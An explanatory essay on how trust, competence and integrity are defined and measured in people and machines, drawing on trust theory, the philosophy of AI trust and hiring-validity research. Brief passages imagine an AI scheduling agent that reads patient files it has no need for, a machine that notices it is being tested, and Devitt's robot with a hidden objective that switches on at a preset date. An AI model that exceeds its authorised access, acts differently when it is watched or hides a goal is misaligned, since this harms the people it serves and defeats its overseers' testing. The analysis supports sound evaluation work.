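# Measuring competence and trustworthiness in people and in machines

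## What competence and trustworthiness are, and what measuring them requires

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another agent's actions because one expects it to do its part. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make an agent worth trusting in a given matter, whether or not anyone sees them. These qualities include competence, which is the lasting ability to do a kind of task well, and character traits such as honesty and goodwill. Psychologists, management scholars and engineers have studied trust for decades, at first mostly between people and later also between people and machines. In both settings, the person deciding whether to trust can rarely inspect these qualities.

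Suppose a patient with a damaged heart valve has to choose between two surgeons. She can read their diplomas, notice how each of them talks to her, and perhaps get a friend's opinion, but she can't watch them operate, and she will be unconscious during her own surgery. Even if a surgeon is skilled, she may wonder whether someone who earns money by operating would tell her if she didn't need the operation. Now suppose the hospital offers her a computer program that takes her heart scan and returns a diagnosis. Her only evidence about the program is an accuracy figure from the company that sells it, and she can no more check the diagnosis than she can check the surgeon's stitches. If she lets the surgeon operate or acts on the diagnosis, she is relying on the surgeon or the program. Reliance here refers only to conduct, because people rely on agents they trust and also on agents they don't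 trust when there is nobody else.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research on trust starts from one definition. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to a second party's actions because the first expects the second to do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls this the most widely used and accepted definition.

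Much of the 1995 paper distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and risk-taking. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. This cooperation doesn't require trust, because the employee has little to lose. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but this isn't trust because the farmer can't have a relationship with the weather.

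Why does one person trust another in particular? Earlier writers had proposed anything from a single characteristic to a list of ten. Mayer and colleagues went through more than twenty of these accounts and folded them into three grounds:

- Ability is the group of skills that let someone have influence within a specific domain. The restriction to a domain is important. A company may trust a gifted analyst with the numbers and still not want him to phone its biggest customer.
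- Benevolence is wanting the good of the one who trusts, apart from any profit in it. A mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to is the standard example.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts. Consistency alone won't do, because a person can be consistently selfish.

(Aristotle had something close to this. A footnote in the paper points out that the *Rhetoric* traces a speaker's credibility to intelligence, character and goodwill.)

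The three can come apart. A would-be mentor may be brilliant and scrupulously honest and have no particular attachment to the junior employee who is wondering whether to confess a mistake to him. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company's politics can wreck a career while trying to help it. Benevolence and integrity are the hardest pair to keep separate, and Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, have a good case for doing so. A bank's lending program favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who think this unfair can regard the program as benevolent towards them and low in integrity, both at once. (Whether such words apply to a program at all, or only to the bank behind it, is a separate question.)

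*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) uses Dietz and Den Hartog's extended version of the model, which adds predictability as a fourth ground for trust. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier point about the boss and the bad news. Predictability is no reason to trust a hostile boss, but if someone already seems able or honest, it makes it safer to assume they still will be next year. In the extended model, predictability reinforces the other three grounds.

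The 1995 model has two further parts, the truster's propensity to trust and risk. Mayer and colleagues treated propensity as a stable trait. It matters most before the truster has any information about the other party, though it can also sway judgment when the evidence is mixed, as with a manager who is generous to one employee and underhand with everyone else. Risk arises only when a person acts on the willingness to be vulnerable, for example by handing over the important account or lying down on the operating table. In the model, a person takes that step only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. The patient might trust her surgeon a good deal and still decline a dangerous operation for a mild complaint.

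That comparison is imprecise because the paper offers no common unit for trust and risk. The model is best read as a list of what to look at. It consists of six propositions drawn from earlier literature, none of which the paper tested, and it doesn't specify how low one of the three grounds can fall before trust fails.

### Actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour

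In the 1995 model, benevolence is the extent to which the truster *believes* that the other wants to do good, and integrity is likewise the truster's perception. A successful swindler would score high on ability, benevolence and integrity. The model therefore explains why people trust, but is little help in judging whether they are right to. Judging that requires treating all three as facts about the agent, which an observer can get wrong.

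Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, make the separation explicit. On the agent's side there is actual trustworthiness. On the observer's side there is perceived trustworthiness, which is what the observer believes about the agent's qualities. Trust is the willingness that grows partly out of this belief, and trusting behaviour is what the person then does. Any neighbouring two of these can part company:

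- An excellent surgeon with a cold manner has high actual trustworthiness and may have low perceived trustworthiness.
- Two patients can hold the same high opinion of him and differ in their willingness to put themselves in his hands, because one of them finds it hard to trust anybody.
- A patient on an island with one surgeon may have no trust in him and go ahead anyway. Her behaviour looks exactly like that of someone who trusts him.

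Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure and conformity can produce the same misleading appearance. So one cannot infer trust directly from behaviour, or trustworthiness from trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude that users have to grant. Users may withhold trust from a system that deserves it.

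Definitions differ on where trust falls in the sequence from belief to behaviour. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. They class trust as an attitude, whereas the 1995 definition treats it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention, the next step in the scheme. The difference affects how a questionnaire should be worded, but it can be ignored for most other purposes because both definitions distinguish trust from reliance.

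Cues link actual trustworthiness to perceived trustworthiness. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on users' trust, starts from the premise that users cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly and so interpret whatever cues they have. The patient's cues are the diploma, the friend's opinion and the company's accuracy figure. How good her judgement can be depends on whether these cues are related to surgical or diagnostic skill, and on whether she notices the ones that are. Some cues also come from the provider, and *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of the research literature, observes that providers are unlikely to design systems that show users how mediocre they are.

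### Calibrated trust

What the patient should want is trust that matches its object, and more trust is no improvement if the surgeon is bad. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, here filled in with the surgeon:

| | Surgeon is trustworthy | Surgeon is not trustworthy |
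|---|---|---|
| Patient trusts him | Warranted trust: she is willing to let a good surgeon operate | Unwarranted trust: she is willing to let a bad one operate |
| Patient distrusts him | Unwarranted distrust: she turns away from help she could have had | Warranted distrust: she turns away from a bad surgeon |

Calibrated trust rises and falls with an agent's actual trustworthiness, which keeps people out of the top right and bottom left cells. Lee and See call the corresponding failures in behavior misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

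On Miller's account, trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness *causes* it, so landing in the right cell is not quite enough. A patient who picks a superb surgeon because she likes the waiting room has been lucky, and the same method could lead her to a bad one next time. Miller also concedes that the table is too simple, since trust comes in degrees and changes with experience. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability make only small differences to it, as when a patient feels much the same about a brilliant surgeon and a passable one. Trust has high specificity if it is tied to particular functions and times. For example, someone might trust the diagnostic program on adult hearts but not on children's, or stop trusting it for a while after a software update.

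The question "do you trust him?" is incomplete because trust is specific to a task and its circumstances. Mayer and colleagues respond by asking, "trust them to do what?", and Toreini and colleagues quote a fuller formula in which A trusts B to do X when Z pertains. In an example from Duenser and Douglas, a system that deserves trust for medical advice may deserve none for legal advice.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which column of the table the agent belongs in. Miller criticizes researchers who count it as a success when an explanation or display makes people trust a machine more. If the machine is poor, trust should have gone down. Without a separate estimate of the machine's actual trustworthiness, nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement or a deterioration.

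### What a measurement needs

Measurement reliability means that repeated measurements agree. For an exam or an interview, it can also mean that different raters agree. If a man who weighs 70 kilos steps on bathroom scales five times and they read 73 each time, the scales have excellent reliability, but they overstate his weight by three kilos.

Validity is how far a measurement captures what people say it measures and supports the use they make of it. Whether these scales are valid therefore depends on what they are used for. Suppose a parent weighs a 12-kilo child on them to work out a dose of medicine by body weight. The display reads 15, and the dose comes out a quarter too high. The man can still use the same scales to follow his diet, because the three-kilo error cancels when he subtracts one reading from another.

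Repeated weighing would never reveal the fault. If the scales varied at random between 67 and 73, the average of many readings would be close to the true weight, but averaging can't remove an error that is the same every time. He needs an outside reference, such as a certified 20-kilo weight, which the scales will show as 23. The certified weight serves as an answer key, an independent record of the right answers, which researchers also call ground truth or a gold standard.

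A criterion is the outcome used to check a test, such as later job performance for a hiring test. A test can rank people very well on the criterion and still be bad at identifying who is above a cutoff. Suppose a boxing coach uses scales that read too heavy to predict which of his fighters will make their weight limits. His criterion is the official weigh-in. The scales put the fighters in exactly the right order, but they lead him to tell several fighters to lose weight when they were already under their limits.

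Surgical skill has no reference standard like the certified weights used to check a scale. Schlicker and colleagues make the general point that characteristics such as cognitive ability and personality have no true value that anyone could observe directly. Societies define these characteristics, revise the definitions, and build tests on them. A particular task may well have a known correct answer. For example, examining the tissue can settle whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether the doctor will diagnose the next patient correctly, which is what that patient wants to know.

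### From performance to competence

We infer an agent's competence from its performance, which is what it did on one occasion under particular conditions. That inference always needs some theory of how performance and competence are connected, even if nobody states it.

If each of a surgeon's operations carries an independent 2 per cent risk of death, the chance that he loses none of fifty patients is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent. For a surgeon with a 4 per cent risk, it is about 13 per cent. A record of fifty operations without a death therefore favours the lower risk over the higher by a little less than three to one, which is useful but not conclusive evidence. This calculation also assumes that the patients were alike and that the surgeon's skill stayed constant.

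The assumption about patients can reverse a comparison between surgeons. In an invented example, one surgeon operated on 150 routine patients and lost 3, and on 50 frail patients and lost 6. A colleague operated on 100 routine patients and lost 1, and on 100 frail patients and lost 10. The colleague has the higher death rate overall, 5.5 per cent against 4.5, but the lower rate with each kind of patient. Anyone who ranks the two by their totals is assuming that the mix of patients makes no difference. The quality of the surgical team, equipment, and fatigue can cause similar errors, some making a surgeon look better than he is and others worse.

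Character is also difficult to measure because the same performance can have several explanations. Mayer and colleagues note that a manager may attribute an employee's good or bad performance to ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on the situation. A surgeon who does not mention a complication may have missed it or hidden it. Mayer and colleagues also observe that strong controls can hinder trust, because people may attribute good conduct to the controls. This problem seems to affect judgments of integrity much more than judgments of competence. Being examined does not steady a clumsy surgeon's hands, but a dishonest surgeon has every reason to report his complications in full while the hospital is auditing him.

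## Whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable

A surgeon who hides a complication betrays his patient. A diagnostic program that misreads a patient's scan may do as much harm, but it sounds odd to say that the program betrayed her. Many philosophers take this oddness seriously, and some conclude that people can rely on machines but can't properly trust them. Whether they are right affects what evaluators should measure. If a machine has a failure rate but nothing like a character, questions about honesty apply to the people who built and sold it. If it has something like a character, evaluators need a way to examine that too.

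### Good will and self-interest

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their good will, rather than on their habits, their fear, or any other motive they could have while wishing us harm. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, for example, customers may keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go, and count on new security guards to scare off poisoners. They have stopped trusting other people and now rely on those people's fear.

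Trust and reliance also fail differently. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits and he had no part in the arrangement.

Baier argues that when people trust someone, they let that person look after a thing they value, with some discretion about how to do it. Even a small errand involves discretion. If a child sent to post a letter finds the mailbox sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. But a surgeon can also use discretion to pass off negligence, or even malice, as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep both the patient's trust and the chance to harm her again. Trusting him therefore includes trusting him not to mislead her about how he used his discretion.

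The political theorist Russell Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, gives good will a much smaller role. On his account, trust usually rests on what he calls encapsulated interest. Two people do things for each other over time, and one is quite sure that the other values the relationship enough to want it to continue, and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests into account. Hardin doesn't claim that this makes betrayal impossible. He accepts that people sometimes trust because they know of a moral commitment, but he thinks this is much rarer.

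Baier and Hardin disagree about whether counting on a shopkeeper's concern for profit amounts to trust. Baier considers it mere reliance, and thinks customers trust him only if they also believe he would rather they weren't harmed. For Hardin, relying on a shopkeeper because he wants to keep a regular customer is close to a standard case of trust. But Hardin's account has trouble with relationships that are about to end. A surgeon on his last day before retirement loses little by neglecting his last patient. If she is right to trust him anyway, it must be because of his conscience or professional pride, and Hardin considers trust on those grounds rare.

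### Ryan's case against trusting AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these ideas to machines and sorts theories of trust into three kinds. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do a certain thing, whatever their motive. On the affective account, which Ryan takes partly from Baier, the trusted person must act out of good will towards the person who trusts them. On the normative account, the trusted person must have an obligation that they can understand and answer for.

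All three accounts require that the truster has confidence in the other party, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. Ryan grants that AI can meet these conditions. A passenger can feel confident in a self-driving car, the car may drive well, and the passenger's life depends on it. The affective and normative accounts also require that the other party could betray the truster and that it acts from the right sort of motive. Ryan argues that AI fails these further conditions because it lacks the conscious feeling needed to care that someone is counting on it, so it can't act from good will. He also argues that it can't bear an obligation because it isn't a fit target for blame.

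Ryan thinks the remaining account, the rational one, describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour as accurately as they could a decent employer's, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. Trust must therefore involve something besides prediction.

Ryan also uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between judging someone dependable and placing trust in them. Judgments of dependability rest on past performance, and competent judges with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Placing trust is a commitment about the future, over which people with the same evidence may reasonably differ. For example, one side in a war may sign a peace treaty with an enemy who broke the last one. People do seem to trust in this way, but it makes trust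 harder to assess, because if trust may go well beyond the evidence, a separate standard is needed for when it has gone too far.

Ryan's paper criticises the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the organisations and people around it. Ryan agrees that the organisations and people should be trustworthy. But he thinks that calling for trustworthy technology encourages people to see machines as human, undermines the value of trust between people, and gives companies something else to blame. A car maker whose self-driving system causes a crash shouldn't be able to excuse itself by saying that the car made its own decision. He thinks the group should say "reliable AI" or drop the adjective.

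The worry about blame is a good one and doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. The claim that AI can't be a trustee is weaker. Ryan holds that only full moral agents can betray trust, but Baier is happy to trust a small child with a letter, and a small child is not a full moral agent. There seem to be cases between a friend and a lift. The argument about feeling assumes that good will has to feel like something. A patient might reply that she needs a surgeon who dependably protects her interests, even when he could get away with neglecting them, and that it doesn't matter to her whether he feels any warmth.

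### Replies on behalf of machines

A general objection to Ryan's argument is that its conclusion comes from the choice of definition. Philosophers built their accounts of trust around people, who can withhold their abilities. A competent driver may be tired, bribed or annoyed with his passenger, so a definition of trust in drivers needs a clause about motives. If a machine cannot withhold its competence, the definition doesn't need that clause. This objection is convincing for a program that takes a heart scan and returns a diagnosis. It is less convincing for an AI agent (a program built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools), because an agent can do its job in many ways, some of which may be bad for the user.

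Another reply starts from trust in groups. Baier allows that people trust firms and nations, and Buechner and Tavani, whom Ryan discusses, extend the idea to networks of people and software. They point out that an airline passenger can resent the airline for poor service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if the passenger trusts the airline as a whole and not each of its staff, that trust doesn't extend to each piece of the airline's software either. He seems right, but the example shows only that trust in a network doesn't automatically pass to its parts. Some part of it might still earn trust in another way.

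Standards bodies avoid the problem by leaving motives out of their definitions. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) start from the International Organization for Standardization's definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable manner, which a machine can clearly have. They then reword it as an attribute that results from meeting expectations, and that observers give a system when its behaviour fits their idea of how someone should do the task. Their example is a robot pouring water. If it moves awkwardly, people doubt that the water will reach the glass. But a jerky robot that never spills deserves more confidence than a graceful one that does, and the rewording drops the word "verifiable", which would have made people check for spills.

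Some writers argue from how people behave. Coeckelbergh, another philosopher whom Ryan answers, speaks of "quasi trust" in machines that appear to us as social others. *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust* (Atkinson and Clark, 2013) likewise argues that engineers should apply research on trust between people to machines, because people treat machines as social actors. Atkinson and Clark interviewed specialists about Robonaut, a robotic assistant for astronauts. The astronauts said that safety and predictability were the key to their trust, but the developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit had overcome the astronauts' distrust, though the suit presumably made it no safer. Atkinson and Clark also warn that the shortcuts people use to judge each other are likely to mislead them about machines. People's habit of trusting machines therefore leaves open whether the machines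 deserve that trust.

### Whether system reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan that today's AI can't be morally trustworthy, and add that it wouldn't help much if it were. They call an agent reliable at a task if it tends to succeed in the situations that arise and would also succeed in relevant situations that haven't arisen. Moral trustworthiness also requires doing the right thing for the right reasons. A machine can follow rules, but on the theory they adopt from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, an agent follows a norm only if it feels the norm's pull or understands it as a norm.

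Dorsch and Deroy's main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores incoming calls about possible mistreatment of children. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score. Below it, a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information, so she needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Dorsch and Deroy ask what would happen if a person of perfect moral character replaced the program. In their view, the screener would be no better off, because a person can be good without knowing which facts about a family predict harm, and an amoral agent with better statistics might do the job better. They would rather give the screener a second number that indicates how far to rely on the score, and an explanation of what drove the score, such as a parent's recent drug charge.

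Dorsch and Deroy argue that people rely on moral trust, or trust in someone's character, when they have no evidence of competence. Their example is letting your partner cut your hair for the first time. You have no record of haircuts to go on, but you know your partner will be careful because they would hate to upset you. Dorsch and Deroy think a system that its developers have trained and tested against an answer key needs no such trust, because there is already evidence of its competence.

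The second number needs more care than they give it. They suggest the F1-score, which combines two measures of a classifier:

- Precision, P, is the share of the cases it flags that are real.
- Recall, R, is the share of the real cases that it flags.

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls concern children at serious risk, and a tool flags 100 calls, 80 of them correctly. Then P and R are both 0.8, and so is F1. F1 measures performance across the whole test, but Dorsch and Deroy treat it as the system's confidence in a particular case. It is 0.8 for every call, however much information the family's file contains. The screener needs a probability for the case in front of her, and evidence that about 80 in every 100 cases given a probability of 80 per cent turn out as predicted. Dorsch and Deroy's proposal still works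 with such probabilities in place of F1. They mention that some models produce probabilities for single cases, and they cite experiments in which people who saw scores of this kind relied on AI more appropriately.

The answer key is a bigger difficulty. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long term, which is a fact about the agency and only indirectly about the child. Screeners also complain that the score rises with repeated allegations, even when parents in a custody battle are reporting each other out of spite. A tool could therefore match its key closely and still be misleading about danger. Many uses of AI have no key at all. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems that have one, and say that using a machine in situations it wasn't trained for is bad engineering. People now give general-purpose language models many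 jobs that nobody has tested them on, which puts them in roughly the same position as someone handing their partner the scissors.

Dorsch and Deroy may also undervalue honesty. If an honest colleague did the program's job, she would tell the screener when the file was thin and she was guessing, which is the information Dorsch and Deroy want from the second number. They would answer that engineers can build a machine with no moral sense that gives the same warning. That is true, but the screener then depends on the engineers to have built it properly and to have been truthful about doing so.

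### Devitt's two components

Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, accommodates both sides with a model from management research that treats trust as a function of competence and integrity. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience, while integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. Devitt doesn't specify the function, so the model doesn't show whether great competence can make up for a lack of integrity, or the reverse.

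An anonymous reviewer objected to the place of reliability in the model. The reviewer argued that skills and experience produce competence, but reliability is only a sign of it, as a low temperature is a sign of cold weather and not its cause. Devitt replied that reliability is a real property of a trustworthy system and can vary separately from skills and experience. Her example is a skilled carpenter with years of experience who starts drinking after a divorce and no longer does dependable work.

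The carpenter shows that skill and experience aren't enough for steady performance, but his case doesn't quite answer the reviewer. Drinking spoils his work, and his customers find out through missed appointments and crooked shelves. The difference between the cause and its signs is important for measurement, because anyone who enters a failure rate as one component of competence and then uses it as evidence of skill has counted it twice. Devitt concedes that the model needs a lot more work.

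She suggests that the machine may not need integrity of its own. Most users couldn't follow an account of its algorithms even in plain language, so honesty could be the duty of the engineers and companies, who would report the technical details to regulators and other experts. She also points out that whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the use. A harvesting robot that drops one pepper in ten may be good enough, but a rescue robot with the same algorithms would drop one child in ten.

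Devitt also expects that, if an agent's integrity stays the same, trust will rise with its competence up to the human level, peak there, and fall as its abilities move beyond what people can understand. She says this curve still needs empirical testing. Her main illustration is the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game made no sense to top players, and Lee was so shocked that he left the table, but it turned out to be a very strong move. She imagines soldiers receiving an equally baffling order from an AI commander.

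Lee was AlphaGo's opponent, however, and did not have to rely on it, so his shock is poor evidence about trust. Devitt herself observes that people follow Google Maps without knowing or caring how it works. Perhaps being able to check a machine's results matters more than understanding it. A driver soon learns whether the route was good, while the soldiers might learn too late. Even if the curve is right, and people trust a machine less as it improves beyond the peak, this does not show how much trust the machine deserves.

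### What each position would have people measure

Baier and Hardin weren't writing about AI, so the first two rows below extend their accounts to it.

| Position | What makes an agent worth trusting | What to measure when the agent is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Good will in the use of discretion | The makers' conduct, and the machine's own dispositions if any of them amount to good will |
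| Hardin | An interest in continuing the relationship | What the makers stand to lose by letting users down |
| Ryan | Good will or moral responsibility, both of which AI lacks | The machine's failure rates and, separately, the makers' conduct |
| Dorsch and Deroy | Doing the right thing for the right reasons, which decision-support systems don't need | Failure rates across situations, and whether stated confidence matches them |
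| Devitt | Competence and integrity | Failure rates, and the makers' honesty towards regulators |

A machine's failure rate can be a poor guide to its maker's honesty. A company may discover that its diagnostic program does badly on scans from older scanners and keep quiet about it. The program's published accuracy could still be correct for newer scanners, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss the dishonesty. Another company might be frank about the limits of a mediocre program.

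Evidence about a machine's failure rate and its makers' honesty can still miss problems with how the machine behaves. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to patient records so that it can schedule appointments. The agent schedules them well, and its makers have been open about everything they know, but it also reads files it has no need to read. People would naturally say that a human clerk who did this lacked integrity.

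### Integrity defined by behaviour

Mayer and colleagues defined integrity as keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts. One could try to define it for machines by behaviour alone. A machine would then have integrity in a job if, in every situation the job may bring, it stays within the limits that the people it works for have authorised and reports truthfully what it did. That includes situations where nobody is watching and crossing a limit would help it finish the task.

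Baier's account gives this some support. In one of her examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. Baier says he has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however great his good will. So even on a theory based on good will, a trustworthy person must also keep to the job they were given, and the parents can check this by looking at the nursery.

The definition needs a restriction, because a door lock that stays within its limits with nobody watching would otherwise count as trustworthy. The word "trustworthy" is useful only for agents with some discretion they could abuse. The heart-scan program has hardly any, so its failure rate covers nearly everything we need to know before relying on it, but the scheduling agent has enough discretion that we also need to know how it uses it.

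Discretion creates a problem because nobody can write down all its limits in advance. The parent who sent the child out with a letter gave no instructions about sealed mailboxes. Devitt describes a driver who finds a fallen branch on the road, checks that it is safe, and crosses the double yellow lines to get round it. Most people would think she had acted properly. A self-driving car could obey the rule by waiting behind the branch for hours, but it would be dangerous if it crossed the lines whenever that saved time. Testers must judge which departures the people who wrote the rule would have accepted. They may disagree, so even a purely behavioural measure of integrity depends partly on human opinion.

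Who sets a machine's limits also matters. If a hospital set its diagnostic software to recommend profitable operations that patients didn't need, the software would stay within its authorised limits by recommending them. The hospital could call that integrity, but a patient couldn't, because she never accepted the principle of recommending operations for profit.

An employer who behaves well only because he fears the law can have a spotless record and still fail the definition of behavioural integrity, because it covers every situation the job may bring, including a change in the law or a day when nobody could find out. Dorsch and Deroy's definition of reliability also covers situations that haven't arisen. If staying within limits counts as a task, behavioural integrity becomes a special case of what they call reliability, and much of the difference between a reliable machine and a trustworthy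 one disappears. The remaining difference is moral. Dorsch and Deroy would still say that the machine follows rules without grasping any norm, and Ryan would still want its makers to answer for any breach. Both points seem correct, and a hospital could accept them and use the behavioural measure anyway.

Motives still matter on this definition. Someone who knows that the employer acts out of fear can predict what he will do once the fear is gone, which she couldn't do from his record alone. Knowing how a machine produces its behaviour could help predict its actions in the same way. Without that knowledge, a tester has only the behaviour to go on, and she can't record what a machine does when nobody is recording it. She can at best hide the fact that she is recording, and a capable machine may detect signs of a test.

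In the worst case Devitt describes, malicious programmers build a robot that behaves perfectly through hundreds of real situations and thousands of simulated ones, then switches to a secret objective on a preset date. Ordinary statistics would make the robot look safe. A machine that broke its limits in one of every 1,000 situations would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 independent tests without a breach. But that calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the machine will meet, and no test before the date can sample what happens after it.

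This robot never had integrity by the behavioural definition, so the example doesn't refute that definition. It does show that testing alone can't prove integrity. An inspector who read the robot's program might find the switch, and an investigator might get a programmer to reveal it. A similar tendency that a language model picked up during training would be harder to detect, because there might be no line of code to find and nobody who had decided to put it there.

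## How well tests, interviews and ratings measure competence in people

Measuring a job applicant's competence should be easier than measuring a robot's integrity, because ordinary applicants don't have a secret goal that they will start pursuing on a set date. Psychologists have compared how people do on hiring tests with how they do at work for about a century, and have learned a good deal about which methods help. They have also learned, mostly since 2022, that they had overrated many of those methods.

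### How researchers validate a hiring method

To validate a hiring method, researchers score a group of people on it, measure how well they do the job, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means that high scorers do the job no better on average than low scorers, and a correlation of 1 means that the scores predict performance perfectly. Personnel psychologists call this correlation the method's validity, and they call job performance the criterion.

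In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and compare the scores with the applicants' job performance months or years later. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and compare the scores with how well those employees are doing now. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80 per cent of the research, but they leave out everyone the employer turned away.

A 1998 article by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard summary of this research for more than two decades. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of its figures were too high. The table takes both sets of figures from their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column gives the value that validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

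| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata (weighted questions about a person's past) | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
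| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions about the job, and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample, the applicant does a piece of the actual job. Most of the methods near the top of the table are specific to a job, while general mental ability tests, which resemble IQ tests, are the same for everybody. An employer can't give a work sample or a knowledge test to people it plans to train from scratch.

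What does a validity of .42 buy? Suppose that scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, and that a company hires the top-scoring half of its applicants. The share of those hires who turn out to be better than the median applicant is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity and the angle is in radians. For structured interviews this comes to about 64 per cent. It is about 56 per cent for unstructured interviews and 52 per cent for years of experience, while tossing a coin would give 50.

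An employer with many applicants can do better by being more selective. On the same assumptions, if performance and scores are both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, the average hire's performance is r times the average hire's score. The average score is 0.80 for the top half of applicants and 1.75 for the top tenth. With structured interviews, hiring the top half therefore raises average performance by about a third of a standard deviation. Hiring the top tenth raises it by 0.74, which puts the average hire ahead of roughly 77 per cent of applicants. Hiring the tenth with the most years of experience raises it by only 0.12.

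### Range restriction

Suppose a hospital hires only surgeons who came in the top few per cent of an examination. Their scores are nearly the same, so differences in score can't explain much of the difference in how well they operate. A researcher who studied only these surgeons might conclude that the examination was useless, even if it had kept out hundreds of bad ones. This is range restriction. Since employers want to know how well a method works among applicants, researchers correct the correlation upwards with the formula

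corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired.

U depends on how the company chose its staff. If it hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, U is 1.67. If it hired them by some other method, such as an interview, the range of their test scores is narrower only to the extent that people who interview well also test well. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above .50 between different types of hiring method, and at a correlation of .50, U is usually below about 1.1.

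Earlier researchers seldom knew U for each study they were combining, so they applied the average from the studies that reported it to all the rest. But calculating U directly requires applicants' scores, which usually only predictive studies have. As Sackett and colleagues pointed out, the many concurrent studies therefore got a correction based mainly on predictive studies. For example, if a concurrent study observed a correlation of .25, a U of 1.67 would raise it to .40, whereas a U of 1.1 would raise it only to .27.

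Their own policy is not to correct when they lack a sound estimate of U, and to accept a slightly low result. Critics object that this throws away good evidence, especially about ability tests. They say that concurrent samples are often restricted too, and that concurrent and predictive studies of ability tests find similar correlations.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer the point about similar correlations with a 1984 analysis that some of the critics had cited. In that analysis, the average observed validity of ability tests was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where employers ignored the test when hiring, and .26 in those where they used it. Range restriction would produce this order, though the gaps are modest.

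The other part of the dispute concerns a large set of studies by the US Employment Service. Hunter had no applicant scores for them, so he pooled workers from many jobs as a stand-in, and estimated that scores among applicants were about 50 per cent more spread out than among workers in a single job. Sackett and colleagues tried nearly the same method on a newer set of about 38,000 people and got 6 per cent. They get about 16 per cent from a later reanalysis of the older data. Under the formula, the validity of ability tests stays near .31 if restriction is negligible, rises to about .35 with the 16 per cent figure, and reaches about .44 with Hunter's. Hunter's figure looks the least likely of the three, since neither newer calculation comes close to it.

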